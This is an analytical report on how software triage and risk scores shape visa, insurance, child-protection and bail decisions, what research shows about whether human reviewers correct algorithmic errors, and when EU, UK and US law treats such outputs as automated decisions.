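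Applicants did better when they challenged the officer's reasons. In *Safarian* (2023), the officer's notes consisted largely of standard phrases that appeared to come from Chinook. The judge accepted that standard phrases can be proper, but found the reasoning illogical and set the refusal aside. In *Khosravi* (2023), the officer had not properly considered the applicant's study plan. The judge did not blame Chinook for this, but warned that a decision may be unreasonable if a tool shows the officer only part of the application.

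The Federal Court (2024) conducted the fullest examination in *Mehrara v Canada*, decided that October. Fatemah Mehrara, an Iranian with a background in chemical engineering, wanted to study management at a Canadian university so that she could run a production business. The officer refused her application, doubting that her studies made sense for her career and that she would return to Iran. The court set the refusal aside because the officer had not explained why these doubts outweighed her detailed study plan. It ordered a different officer to decide the application again.

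Her lawyers had also argued that Chinook restricted the officer's judgment and that the court should stop presuming that officers who use it have read all the evidence. They submitted a 1,105-page expert affidavit. Justice Battista found their concerns about the officer's judgment speculative and kept the presumption. He reasoned that an applicant can show that an officer overlooked important evidence by pointing out that the officer's reasons don't mention it.

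This approach helps applicants because they can win, as Mehrara did, without proving how the software worked. But it protects people only after a refusal, and it works best when the reasons are visibly poor, since an officer who skimmed the file could still write a plausible explanation.

It also makes it hard for applicants who do blame the software to show how it affected their case, because every day IRCC deletes the material that Chinook generates. The court did not need that material in *Mehrara*, because the error was visible in the reasons and nobody had flagged a risk in the file. But it warned that daily deletion "may not reflect best practice", particularly where the software shows officers risk indicators.

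Those indicators can draw on the Integrity Trends Analysis Tool. According to the judgment, the tool finds applications that match patterns from past misuse, and a risk assessment officer then decides whether to investigate. The officer deciding the visa receives the results of any investigation. IRCC presents this extra human step as protection against refusals based only on a flag. It does help, but the tool still affects whose documents are more likely to be checked again.

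How much time officers spend on each application is disputed. Zeynab Ziaie Moayyed, who represented Mehrara, told New Canadian Media that, based on internal IRCC figures, officers appear to spend less than two minutes on each temporary resident application. In *Mehrara*, the court rejected her side's estimate of how long the officer had spent because it rested on untested assumptions. Reliable timing records would help show whether officers read the documents or mostly rely on Chinook's summary.

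### Britain's streaming tool

The UK Home Office used a more visible form of triage. From 2015, its streaming tool rated visa applications green, amber or red, based partly on nationality. Officers could see the rating, so a red one warned them about the applicant before they began their review. Red applications also received more scrutiny.

The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants, a charity, challenged the tool in court with help from Foxglove, a group that campaigns on technology and the law. They argued that the tool discriminated by race and reinforced its own results. If officers refuse more people of one nationality because the tool rates them red, those refusals can make that nationality look riskier the next time the Home Office updates the tool.

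The Home Office withdrew the tool in August 2020, before a hearing, and promised a redesign. It did not accept the allegations, and no court ruled on them. The case shows that a legal challenge can stop a triage system, but it set no precedent on what such a system may do.

The Home Office still sorts cases with software. Its publicly known tools include the Complexity Application Routing Solution, which routes visit visa applications by how complex they appear, and a system that flags planned marriages for investigation as possible shams. Another tool, Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases, recommends which cases immigration enforcement staff should pursue. Documents obtained by the campaign group Privacy International indicated that officials had to give a reason for rejecting a recommendation but not for accepting one, which would make it easier to accept.

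Unlike the British streaming tool, Canada's system does not show officers a risk colour and cannot recommend a refusal. Both systems, however, send some applicants through quickly and leave others for a fuller examination.

### Cigna's PxDx

Health insurers also use software to separate claims they can pay automatically from those a doctor may deny. Cigna, a large American insurer, used a system called PxDx to check whether the tests and treatments on a claim were ones the company considered appropriate for the diagnosis. If they were not, the claim went to a company doctor to sign the denial.

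ProPublica, a non-profit news organisation, reported in March 2023 that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. At that speed, 300,000 claims would take about 100 hours, compared with 25,000 hours at five minutes each. According to the report, which drew on internal documents and interviews with former employees, doctors could sign denials in batches without opening the patients' files.

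Cigna disputed this account, saying that PxDx was simple sorting technology, not AI, and that it sped up payment for routine, mostly inexpensive procedures. It also pointed out that the review happened after treatment, so it did not stop anyone from receiving care. A patient whose claim is denied may still have to pay the bill.

Patients in California sued Cigna in July 2023. In March 2025 a federal judge dismissed part of the case, *Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*, and let the rest continue. At that stage a judge assumes the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true and decides whether they would support a legal claim. The judge therefore did not decide how long the doctors spent on each claim or whether the denials were wrong.

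If ProPublica's figures are right, PxDx reverses the Canadian arrangement. Canada's software can approve eligibility, but an officer must examine the other applications and give reasons for any refusal. PxDx selected claims for denial, and the doctor merely signed them as required.

### UnitedHealth and nH Predict

UnitedHealth, the largest American health insurer, used a tool called nH Predict to estimate how long elderly patients recovering from an illness or injury would need care, for example in a nursing home. The tool makes its estimate by comparing each patient with earlier ones.

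The families of two deceased patients sued in November 2023 (*Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*). They allege that the company used these estimates to cut off care that doctors considered necessary, and pressed employees to keep stays close to the predicted length. UnitedHealth says the tool helps staff and families plan care, and that its medical directors make coverage decisions under Medicare's rules.

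The complaint's best-known allegation is that the tool has a 90 percent error rate. The figure comes from the share of appealed denials that were reversed, and the complaint also says that only about 0.2 percent of patients appeal. As with Medicare Advantage denials in general, the reversal rate does not show how many uncontested denials were wrong.

In February 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed most of the families' claims against UnitedHealth because federal Medicare law overrides them. He let the families continue with claims that UnitedHealth had broken its contract with patients and its duty of good faith. The company's insurance documents had promised that clinical staff and doctors would make coverage decisions. The judge did not decide whether nH Predict had denied anyone care. The case then moved to the exchange of evidence.

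Drawing on the company's own records, a Senate subcommittee reported in October 2024 that UnitedHealthcare, the group's insurance arm, had denied 10.9 percent of requests for this type of care in 2020 and 22.7 percent in 2022. The company was expanding its use of automation at the time, but it is unclear from these figures how much of the increase was due to nH Predict. More requests may have been unjustified, or the company may have told its human reviewers to be stricter.

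Federal guidance from February 2024 addresses the central allegation. It says a private Medicare plan may use an algorithm to help with a decision, but the plan must consider the individual patient and cannot end coverage for such care solely because software predicted a shorter stay.

### Medicare's WISeR model

In January 2026 the US government began a similar experiment in traditional Medicare, the public insurance program for older and disabled people, which had rarely required approval before treatment. The government plans to run the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction model, or WISeR, for six years in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. It covers selected services, including skin substitutes, some implanted nerve stimulators and a type of knee surgery for arthritis.

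Private technology companies use AI and other software to help review the requests. They can approve a request quickly, but only a licensed clinician can decide that the service does not meet Medicare's rules. A doctor or hospital can correct a rejected request and submit it again. They can also skip advance approval, in which case Medicare's reviewers examine the claim before payment.

The companies receive a share of the money that Medicare saves, adjusted for how well they perform. Supporters see this as a way to cut spending on services with a history of waste and fraud. Critics fear that the companies will reject too many requests because they earn more when Medicare pays for less. A clinician's signature does not remove this incentive if the clinician works for the same company.

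Savings alone would not show whether WISeR works, because wrongful rejections save money too. Useful results would include how often resubmitted requests succeed, how long patients wait, and how many patients give up on treatment after a first rejection. The government could also have independent clinicians review a random sample of unchallenged rejections.

### California's clinician rule

California requires more than a signature. Under its Physicians Make Decisions Act (SB 1120), which took effect in January 2025, only a licensed doctor or another qualified health professional may decide that a treatment is not medically necessary. That person must consider the recommendation of the patient's own doctor, the patient's medical history and the individual circumstances. A doctor who signed a batch of denials at 1.2 seconds each would find it hard to show that they had considered all of these.

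The law still allows insurers to use software, including to approve requests. But a tool may not base its conclusions only on data about groups of patients, a limit directly relevant to predictions like those of nH Predict. The law applies only to health plans and insurers that California regulates, so it excludes many people whose employers pay for their health care directly and those covered by WISeR.

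It also forbids software to "deny, delay, or modify" care on grounds of medical necessity. The word "delay" could matter a great deal for triage. If an insurer's software approves simple requests at once and sends the rest to a clinician with a two-week backlog, the clinician makes every denial, but the software helps determine who waits. Regulators and courts would have to decide whether that wait counts as a delay by the software or as the ordinary time human review takes.

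## Do human decision-makers correct the algorithm's mistakes?

Human decision-makers correct some of the software's mistakes, but they miss others and sometimes overrule it when it was right. Workers on an American child-protection hotline often investigated families whose risk the software had understated. In a randomised trial in Wisconsin, a judge's decisions matched a risk score slightly more often when the judge saw it, but the judge made no fewer errors. Most of this research is about simple risk scores, and there is still little on judges or arbitrators who work from a language model's draft.

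### Automation bias, anchoring and selective adherence

Automation bias, or accepting a machine's output too readily, can lead to two kinds of error. Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2022), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, call these errors of omission and commission. A moderator makes an error of omission by overlooking a threat because the software did not flag the post, and an error of commission by deleting a news photograph, without reading the caption, because the software labelled it as propaganda.

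People can also trust software too little. Psychologists use the term "algorithm aversion" for the tendency to ignore a tool after seeing it make mistakes, even if the tool is more accurate than its user.

Anchoring, the pull of a previously seen number on a person's judgment, can occur even when the person knows the number is meaningless. In *Playing Dice With Criminal Sentences*, Englich, Mussweiler and Strack (2006) asked junior lawyers in Germany to set the prosecutor's demand in a shoplifting case by rolling dice, which the researchers had loaded to total either three or nine. Lawyers who rolled a nine proposed sentences of about eight months on average, compared with about five months for those who rolled a three.

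Something similar can happen in real sentencing. Fogliato and colleagues describe a study from Maryland, where people sometimes miscalculated the sentence that the state's guidelines recommended. When the recommendation was mistakenly low in a case of violent crime, judges tended to be more lenient. When it was mistakenly high, they tended to discount it. The judges therefore corrected recommendations that were too high much better than those that were too low.

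Selective adherence means following advice only when it fits one's prior view. For example, a visa officer who distrusts applicants from a certain country might accept a warning about one of them at once but double-check a favourable rating.

### Following the software and improving the decision

How often reviewers follow the software doesn't show whether they decide better with it. Suppose software recommends an outcome in 1,000 complaints and is wrong in 100. One reviewer overrules it 80 times, correcting 60 wrong recommendations and changing 20 right ones to wrong ones, which leaves 60 errors. Another also overrules it 80 times but corrects only 20 recommendations and makes 60 wrong, which leaves 140 errors. The operator's figures on overruling would be identical, because both reviewers accepted 92 percent of the recommendations.

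The first reviewer improved on the software's results, but might have done just as well or better without it. If that reviewer would have made only 50 errors working alone, the operator would have been better off not using the software. A full test therefore compares the software alone, the human alone and the two together.

In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) review research on risk scores in criminal justice. They cite an analysis of six tools used in pretrial release decisions. The tools scored between 0.64 and 0.73 on a common measure of accuracy. If one person went on to miss court or reoffend and another did not, a tool with an accuracy score of 0.7 would rate the first person as riskier 70 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for a coin toss.

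The tools have some predictive power, but Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the tools have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. Judges often override them, and there is little evidence on when this improves or worsens the decision.

### The child-maltreatment hotline

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, hotline workers decide which reports of possible child abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016, the county began showing them a risk score from 1 to 20. Software used county records to estimate how likely each child was to be the subject of another report or to end up living away from home. It then displayed the highest score for any child in the case. If the score for living away from home was 18 or more, the worker needed a supervisor's approval to close the report without an investigation.

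The county later discovered that the software had sometimes read entries in the records as zero, so workers had seen the wrong score. Most of the errors were small. Researchers could not ethically have shown workers false scores about real children, so the fault offered a rare chance to see how workers responded to them.

De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova analysed the data twice. In their first analysis, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), they found that workers were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, workers investigated almost 60 percent of those whose correct score was higher, but only around 30 percent of the rest. Investigators offered services to more than half of the families they visited in the first group, compared with 15 percent in the second. The workers could not see the correct scores, so they must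 have relied on other information, such as what the caller said.

The 2022 analysis compared 12,680 reports from before the launch with 10,946 from after it, and adjusted for differences between workers, months and types of allegation. It again found that workers avoided errors of omission. They did less well when the software wrongly told them that they needed a supervisor's approval to close a report. Workers seemed to investigate these families more often than similar families without the flag, and the investigations seemed less likely to lead to services, but 41 cases are too few to be sure.

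The earlier analysis looked more favourable on this point because workers investigated 57 percent of reports with a mistaken flag, compared with 66 percent of all flagged reports. Both results can be true, since workers may have overridden mistaken flags more often than correct ones and still investigated more of the wrongly flagged families than they would have without a flag.

The fault also did not affect families at random. Those whose scores were too low may have been at greater risk for reasons that even the correct score did not capture, so workers may have responded to signs of danger without suspecting that the score was wrong. This makes it hard to say how many of the software's mistakes they corrected, but their decisions are still good evidence that they did not follow the score blindly.

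It is less certain that the county made better decisions overall. After the launch, the share of investigated reports that led to services rose from 14 to 17 percent, and the share that reopened an earlier case rose from 11 to 16 percent. This suggests that workers got better at choosing which families to investigate. But the figures are subject to the selective labels problem because they leave out the reports that workers closed without investigating.

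The workers kept the racial gap in investigations smaller than the software alone would have made it. They investigated 62 percent of reports involving Black children and 53 percent of other reports. If the county had investigated only the highest-scoring reports, at the same overall rate, the figures would have been 66 and 51 percent. But the gap had also been nine points before the county introduced the tool, so the tool did not reduce it. Nor does the workers' smaller gap show that their decisions were more accurate.

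### The Dane County trial

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, that gives better evidence on whether a score improves decisions. At a first hearing, a judge there can release an arrested person on a signature bond, which requires no deposit, or demand cash bail. The researchers randomly chose the hearings in which the judge received the results of a tool called the Public Safety Assessment.

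The tool uses age and criminal history to score the risk that someone will miss court, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime. A fixed formula then combines the scores with some local policy choices to produce a recommendation. The researchers calculated the recommendation in every case, so they could measure how often the judge agreed with it by chance or through independent judgment.

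| | Judge did not see it (943 cases) | Judge saw it (948 cases) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Both chose a signature bond | 54.1% | 57.3% |
| Both chose cash bail | 15.8% | 18.2% |
| Tool chose cash bail, judge a signature bond | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Tool chose a signature bond, judge cash bail | 9.4% | 7.4% |

Seeing the recommendation raised the rate at which the judge agreed with it from about 70 to 75.5 percent. The increase has a standard error of two percentage points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. But the judge imposed cash bail in about 25 percent of cases with or without the recommendation, so the tool seems to have affected which defendants had to pay bail more than it affected how many did.

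To find out whether the decisions improved, the researchers had to count two kinds of mistake. The judge could release someone on a signature bond who then missed court or committed a crime, or could demand cash bail from someone who would have done neither on a signature bond. The second kind can't be observed directly, because no one sees how a person given cash bail would have behaved without it (the selective labels problem).

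Randomisation solves part of this problem. Suppose that in 100 hearings without the recommendation, the judge gives 75 people a signature bond, and 62 of them cause no trouble. In 100 hearings with the recommendation, the judge also gives 75 signature bonds, and 64 of those people cause no trouble. Let *N* be the number in each hundred who would cause no trouble on a signature bond. Nobody knows *N*, but random assignment makes it about the same in both groups.

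*unnecessary cash bail without the recommendation = N − 62*

*unnecessary cash bail with the recommendation = N − 64*

Whatever *N* is, the recommendation prevents two unnecessary demands for cash bail. It also reduces the number of people who cause trouble on a signature bond from 13 to 11, which makes four fewer mistakes in total. The researchers could measure such a difference without knowing the total number of mistakes in either group.

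In the real data from Dane County, the tool did not significantly improve the judge's decisions, and the judge's overall rate of mistakes was unchanged. Following the tool in every case would have led to a higher rate of mistakes than the judge made with or without it, for both missed court dates and new violent crime. The tool was especially likely to recommend cash bail for people who would have caused no trouble.

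These are interim results from one county. They also treat bail purely as prediction, whereas a judge may have other reasons for a decision. And cash bail does not always mean jail, because some people pay it.

### When advice confirms a prior view

Even a reviewer who often rejects the software's advice may not be correcting its mistakes. In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) tested for automation bias and selective adherence in three experiments in the Netherlands. Participants assessed teachers using a prediction of each teacher's performance and other evidence that contradicted it. Some believed the prediction came from an algorithm, and others believed it came from a human expert.

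In the first experiment, 605 members of the public were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert. A second experiment with 904 people had the same result. But its participants were more likely to accept a prediction that a teacher would perform poorly if the teacher belonged to an ethnic minority that people often stereotype negatively, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert.

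The third experiment involved 1,345 civil servants. They too showed no special deference to the algorithm, and this time there was no sign of selective adherence. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that a recent scandal had made the civil servants more alert to discrimination. The Dutch tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud with the help of a discriminatory algorithm. If this explanation is right, the effect of the scandal may fade, and civil servants elsewhere may behave more like the public did.

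The experiments tested whether people trust software more than they trust an expert. They do not show that people are good at rejecting bad advice, because participants could have followed wrong advice equally often from the algorithm and the expert.

Dutch police officers also followed advice selectively in an experiment with a realistic mock crime-prediction system. According to *‘Just like I thought’*, they trusted and followed recommendations that matched their professional intuition, and explaining the recommendations did not change their trust. This selectivity should help officers reject some faulty advice. But an officer who follows the software only when it agrees with a decision already made will make the same decisions, including biased ones, as without it.

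Selective adherence can also affect groups differently. Fogliato and colleagues cite research on bail in Kentucky, where judges overrode low and moderate risk ratings more often for Black defendants than for white ones. The software's favourable ratings therefore helped Black defendants less.

Removing sensitive information, such as group membership, from the software will not necessarily correct a reviewer's prejudice. Suppose a reviewer believes that complaints from one group deserve an average score of 70 and those from another deserve 50, when the true average for both is 60. Software that does not use group membership reports an overall average of 60, which fits the reviewer's belief about complaints as a whole and leaves the believed 20-point gap unchallenged. Reporting an average of 60 for each group would contradict the prejudice.

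In *On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions*, Gillis, McLaughlin and Spiess (2021) worked out this effect mathematically and tested it in the laboratory. Participants estimated people's scores on a maths test from their age, gender and education, with the average score of similar people as a guide. When the average combined men and women, participants rated women lower than men overall, although women had done better. When they saw separate averages for men and women, the difference disappeared. The experimental results are preliminary, and there may be legal or moral reasons to exclude gender anyway. But someone auditing only the software could have preferred the version that led to more biased human decisions.

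### Why the results differ

One likely reason why the hotline workers did well is that they had independent information. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe the difference between software and human predictions in roughly this way:

*software's prediction = f(recorded facts)*

*human's prediction = g(recorded facts, unrecorded facts, noise)*

Human review works well when useful unrecorded facts, which might include remorse or something a caller said, outweigh the noise in human judgment. That noise includes the effects of tiredness and of cues that have little to do with the outcome, such as a person's manner in court. Hotline workers heard the allegations and could look up the original county records, which still showed the entries that the software had read as zero. Many had also done the job before the tool existed, so they knew how to assess a family without a score. New workers who have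 always had a score may find this harder.

Whether people correct an error also depends on how visible it is. A worker can notice that a family with several earlier reports has a suspiciously low score, but a judge has no comparable way to check a prediction that someone will miss court, because it hasn't happened yet. In disputes, a reviewer who reads the documents should find it easier to notice that the software overlooked one than that it misjudged whether a witness is honest.

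Correcting an algorithm's mistakes takes time. Research that Fogliato and colleagues cite found that people rely more on software when they are under time pressure or the task is complex, and less when they have to answer to others for their decisions. If Cigna's doctors spent 1.2 seconds on each claim, they had no time to use their medical knowledge. Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, argues that requiring human oversight can legitimize a faulty system.

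Overruling the software can also take more effort than accepting its recommendation. In Allegheny County, workers needed a supervisor's approval to close a flagged report but not to investigate it, and the researchers saw signs of automation bias in the reports that were wrongly flagged. The approval rule pushed workers towards unnecessary investigations, but it may still have been worthwhile because it also made it harder to overlook a child in real danger.

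Feedback could help reviewers learn when to trust the software, but selective labels (outcomes known for only some decisions) often make that feedback one-sided. A judge who hears only about the people who committed crimes after release may become too cautious. People rely on software less after repeatedly seeing it make the same mistake, which improves decisions only if the software is worse than they are.

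These explanations are plausible, but the studies do not prove them. The hotline researchers could not separate the effects of experience, time and access to records, because all three were present at once. Asking people for their own judgment before showing them the software's output has had mixed results in experiments.

### From risk scores to language models

Most of the evidence comes from tools much simpler than a language model. The Public Safety Assessment adds up points for a few facts, and the Allegheny County tool used statistical models to produce a single number. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found that most risk tools in use still rely on traditional statistics. They could identify only one that used more advanced machine learning, a parole system in Pennsylvania. Their review does not cover software that summarises or drafts legal documents.

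Unlike a score, a draft decision selects facts, cites rules and gives reasons. Errors could be easier to find because a reviewer can compare each statement with the file, but they could also be easier to miss because a wrong draft may read as well as a right one. De-Arteaga and colleagues raised both possibilities for the hotline tool, which gave no explanation for its scores. Showing workers the figures behind a score might have revealed the fault, or it might have discouraged them from opening the original records.

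Few published experiments appear to test judges, arbitrators or content reviewers who receive advice from a language model. The Dane County researchers tested a language model only as a replacement for the judge, and it made worse decisions. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that researchers had earlier given to 31 American federal judges. Precedent strongly influenced the model but a sympathetic portrayal of the defendant did not, and the reverse was true of the judges. A judge and a model that respond to different things might correct each other, but neither experiment had judges decide cases with a language model's advice.

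Medicine offers closer evidence. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a course on using AI. The doctors worked through six written cases and could consult advice from a language model. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three cases. Those doctors scored about 73 percent on diagnostic reasoning, compared with about 85 percent for the others.

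Many of the doctors made errors by following the advice, even though they were trained in medicine and AI and were free to ignore it. The trial was small, and a written case gives a doctor less independent information than a real patient would. But an arbitrator reviewing a draft award is in a similar position, because the case consists entirely of documents. Researchers could test how many errors arbitrators catch by planting some in draft awards on closed cases.

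### Reviewers cannot correct what they never see

Nearly all of these studies examine cases that the researchers or the system gave a person to review. The Dane County judge decided every case in the trial, whatever the tool recommended. The experiments with civil servants, police officers and doctors gave each participant a file to assess. These studies can help predict what a reviewer will do with an escalated complaint, but they provide no information about complaints that triage closes before anyone reads them.

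In the 2020 analysis of the hotline data, workers chose to investigate around 30 percent of the reports with the lowest displayed scores. If the county had automatically closed those reports, workers would have had no chance to disagree with the scores.

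## When does the law treat an early-stage algorithm as having made the decision?

In the European Union, an algorithm's output can itself count as a decision if whoever acts on it relies on it heavily enough. The EU's highest court ruled in 2023 that a credit score could meet this test, even though a separate company, the lender, turned the customer down. In Britain and California, the test is how much a human contributed, while under the EU's AI Act it is mainly what the software is for. When software closes a complaint that nobody has read, no human is involved, but some of these laws may still not apply because closing a complaint is not obviously a decision about the person who sent it.

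### What a signature changes

Many legal protections apply only to solely automated decisions, so adding a human to the process can remove them. Suppose two insurers use the same software to select 1,000 claims for refusal. One sends the refusals automatically, while the other has an employee confirm each one with a click. If a click counts as human involvement, only the first insurer has to follow the rules on automated decisions, even though both would refuse the same claims.

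Clyde argued in *Human-in-the-Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability* (2021) that companies could avoid the protections of EU data protection law simply by setting up human review departments. One of his examples was content moderation, where software chooses which posts a moderator sees.

Europe's data protection authorities had tried to prevent this kind of avoidance. Under their guidelines, revised in 2018, an organisation cannot escape the rules by inventing a human role, and the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. The second insurer's employee would probably not meet that standard. The guidelines help much less where reviewers do their job properly but software has chosen which cases they see.

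### Article 22 of the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, has applied since May 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to certain automated decisions. This right applies only if there is a decision, the decision rests solely on automated processing, and it has legal effects for the person or affects them in a similarly significant way. The preamble's two examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human intervention.

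An organisation may still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. When the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person ask for a human to intervene, give their point of view and contest the decision. This resembles the hearing in Fuller's definition of adjudication, except that it can come after the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must include suitable safeguards.

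Other articles require the organisation to tell people that it makes automated decisions and to give them "meaningful information about the logic involved". Someone who doesn't know that software decided their case is unlikely to contest the result.

### The SCHUFA judgment

SCHUFA is a German company that compares people with others who share their characteristics to predict how likely they are to repay a loan. A lender refused a loan to a woman known in the case as OQ after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and told it to erase some that she said was wrong. SCHUFA gave her her credit score and described its method in broad terms, but treated the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its clients made the actual decisions about contracts.

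In June 2020 the data protection commissioner for the state of Hesse declined to order SCHUFA to do more, and OQ went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden. That court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) whether calculating a score was already an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (case C-634/21, 2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment, the CJEU ruled that it was.

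The CJEU took the three conditions in turn:

1. **A decision.** The GDPR does not define the word, but the preamble allows it to include a "measure". The court read it broadly enough to cover the result of a calculation.
2. **Solely automated processing.** This condition gave little trouble because software produced the score.
3. **A significant effect.** The Wiesbaden court had found that when someone applies to a bank for a loan, too low a score leads to a refusal in almost all cases. The CJEU concluded that such a score affects the applicant significantly.

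When the score is treated as the decision, a bank employee who later signs the refusal doesn't make that decision any less automated, because SCHUFA has already calculated the score. If the refusal were the only decision, the employee's involvement might take it outside Article 22.

The CJEU also considered what would happen if the score were only a preparatory step. SCHUFA would not have made an automated decision, so it would have no duty to explain its score under the rules on such decisions. The bank might have that duty, but it generally would not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score, so nobody could give the customer a proper explanation.

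The CJEU described Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if the person affected does not invoke it. SCHUFA could therefore calculate such scores only under one of the exceptions. The Wiesbaden court seriously doubted that German law provided a valid one, and the CJEU left that question for the Wiesbaden court to decide. The lawyer Ruth Boardman, in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions*, concludes that the credit agency, not just the lender, must comply with Article 22.

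The judgment did not establish that OQ's score was wrong or that she should have received the loan. According to an analysis on Verfassungsblog (2023), the CJEU relied on the Wiesbaden court's description of how lenders behave. Another company could therefore argue that its clients give its scores less weight.

### From credit scores to triage

The reasoning in SCHUFA closely fits some triage systems. Suppose an outside company scores complaints for a consumer ombudsman, whose staff close nearly every complaint with a low score. In both cases, one organisation calculates the score, another acts on it, and a low score almost always decides the outcome.

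The comparison is weaker if the ombudsman runs the software itself. The CJEU stressed that three parties were involved, and this division was partly why the customer was left without an explanation. An ombudsman that both scores and closes complaints holds all the information itself. But the court was also concerned about avoidance of Article 22, and a single organisation could attempt that too by calling its score preparatory.

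It can also be hard to show that staff draw strongly on a score. Suppose they close 980 of the 1,000 complaints with the lowest scores. The software probably changed few outcomes if a second team, working without the scores, would have closed 970 of the same complaints, but it probably changed hundreds if that team would have closed only 600. The CJEU did not need to make this distinction because it accepted the Wiesbaden court's account of the effect of a low score. A complainant might have to make it without access to the ombudsman's data.

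Ranking a queue raises a different problem because a low rank may only delay a case. A three-month wait could seriously affect someone humiliated by a fake video, but it would matter much less in a dispute over a small refund. In SCHUFA, the court did not specify when delay alone is significant enough.

Hiding the score from reviewers could also make Article 22 harder to apply. Canada's visa officers do not see the triage software's analysis of an application. If an EU country used the same design, a refused applicant would struggle to show that an officer had drawn strongly on the software, even though the software had helped determine who faced a full review. The applicant would instead have to argue that the sorting was itself a decision with a significant effect.

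### Drivers, jobseekers and a restricted account

In April 2023, eight months before the SCHUFA judgment, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on claims that drivers had brought against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. Uber had deactivated some drivers' accounts over suspected fraud and said that its staff had reviewed the cases. A lower court had accepted this, but the appeal court did not, because Uber had not shown that the human contribution was much more than symbolic.

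The appeal court also treated Uber's automated matching of drivers with passengers as an automated decision, since it affected what drivers could earn. This part of the ruling may be more useful for triage than the part about deactivation, because matching software distributes a limited supply of work among drivers, much as a ranked queue distributes reviewers' time among complaints. Turki (2026), in *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover*, uses the Uber drivers' requests for their data as an example of how workers can defend their rights.

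Austria's Supreme Administrative Court applied the SCHUFA reasoning to a public body two weeks after the judgment. The Austrian employment service had developed software to triage jobseekers into three groups by their chances of finding work, and its own counsellors were to make the final decision about each person's support. The court held that the software's result could still be an automated decision if it largely determined what the counsellors did, and sent the case back for that question to be examined more closely.

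In July 2024 the Amsterdam District Court considered a case in which the social network X had made a user's account harder to find. The court treated this restriction as an automated decision with a significant effect, partly because the man used the account for his work, so someone who used an account only to follow friends might have lost.

The CJEU returned to the right to an explanation in February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month because of an automated credit check. The court held that people are entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, and that giving them a complex formula is not enough. If a company claims that the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the disputed information to the supervisory authority or court,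 which then weighs the competing interests.

The right to an explanation would help someone find out why software closed a complaint, but it applies only if the closure counts as an automated decision. The person may need the explanation to prove that it does.

### Proposals to change Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law. The article would state when organisations may make automated decisions, instead of beginning with a right not to be subject to them.

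The Commission also wanted to relax the exception for contracts. The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026) reproduces the Commission's explanation that an organisation could use this exception even if a human could have made the decision. At present, a platform that closes complaints automatically would have trouble arguing that this is necessary for its contract with users, because people could read the complaints instead. Under the proposal, that possibility would no longer defeat the argument, but the platform would still have to let users ask for human intervention.

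AK Europa (2026), which represents Austrian workers' interests in Brussels, objected that the Commission was moving away from a general ban. The EU's data protection bodies said the changes needed clarification, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *EDPB and EDPS issue opinion on Digital Omnibus*.

National governments seem to have dropped the idea. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, found that the changes to Article 22 appeared to be missing from the governments' first compromise text. Governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, the date of the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). The Society for Computers & Law's detailed summary, *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*, lists several changes to the GDPR but none to Article 22.

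Negotiations cannot begin until the European Parliament agrees its own position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*. The existing text of Article 22 and the CJEU's interpretation of it therefore still applied in November 2026. The Parliament could still revive the Commission's version.

### The Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA), which has applied in full since February 2024, sets out what a platform must do when it receives a report, restricts a post or handles an appeal. These duties apply whether or not an algorithm's score counts as a decision. The smallest companies are exempt from some of them.

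When someone reports illegal content, the platform must confirm receipt, deal with the report diligently, and tell the person the outcome and how to challenge it. It may use software for this but must disclose this use. It must also give reasons to users whose posts it restricts.

Both the person who posted and the person who reported can then use an internal complaints system for at least six months. Under Article 20(6), the platform must decide these complaints "under the supervision of appropriately qualified staff" and not solely by automated means. Either person can also go to one of the certified outside bodies described earlier.

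The law therefore lets software answer the first report but requires human involvement in the appeal. It is less clear how much involvement is enough, because a person can supervise the process without reading every appeal. Suppose software decides 10,000 appeals a day and a qualified employee checks 50. The platform could say that the employee supervises all of them, and a user could answer that the other 9,950 decisions were solely automated. Automatically closing an unread appeal is more clearly a breach, because no one has supervised the decision and the user has received no reasoned answer.

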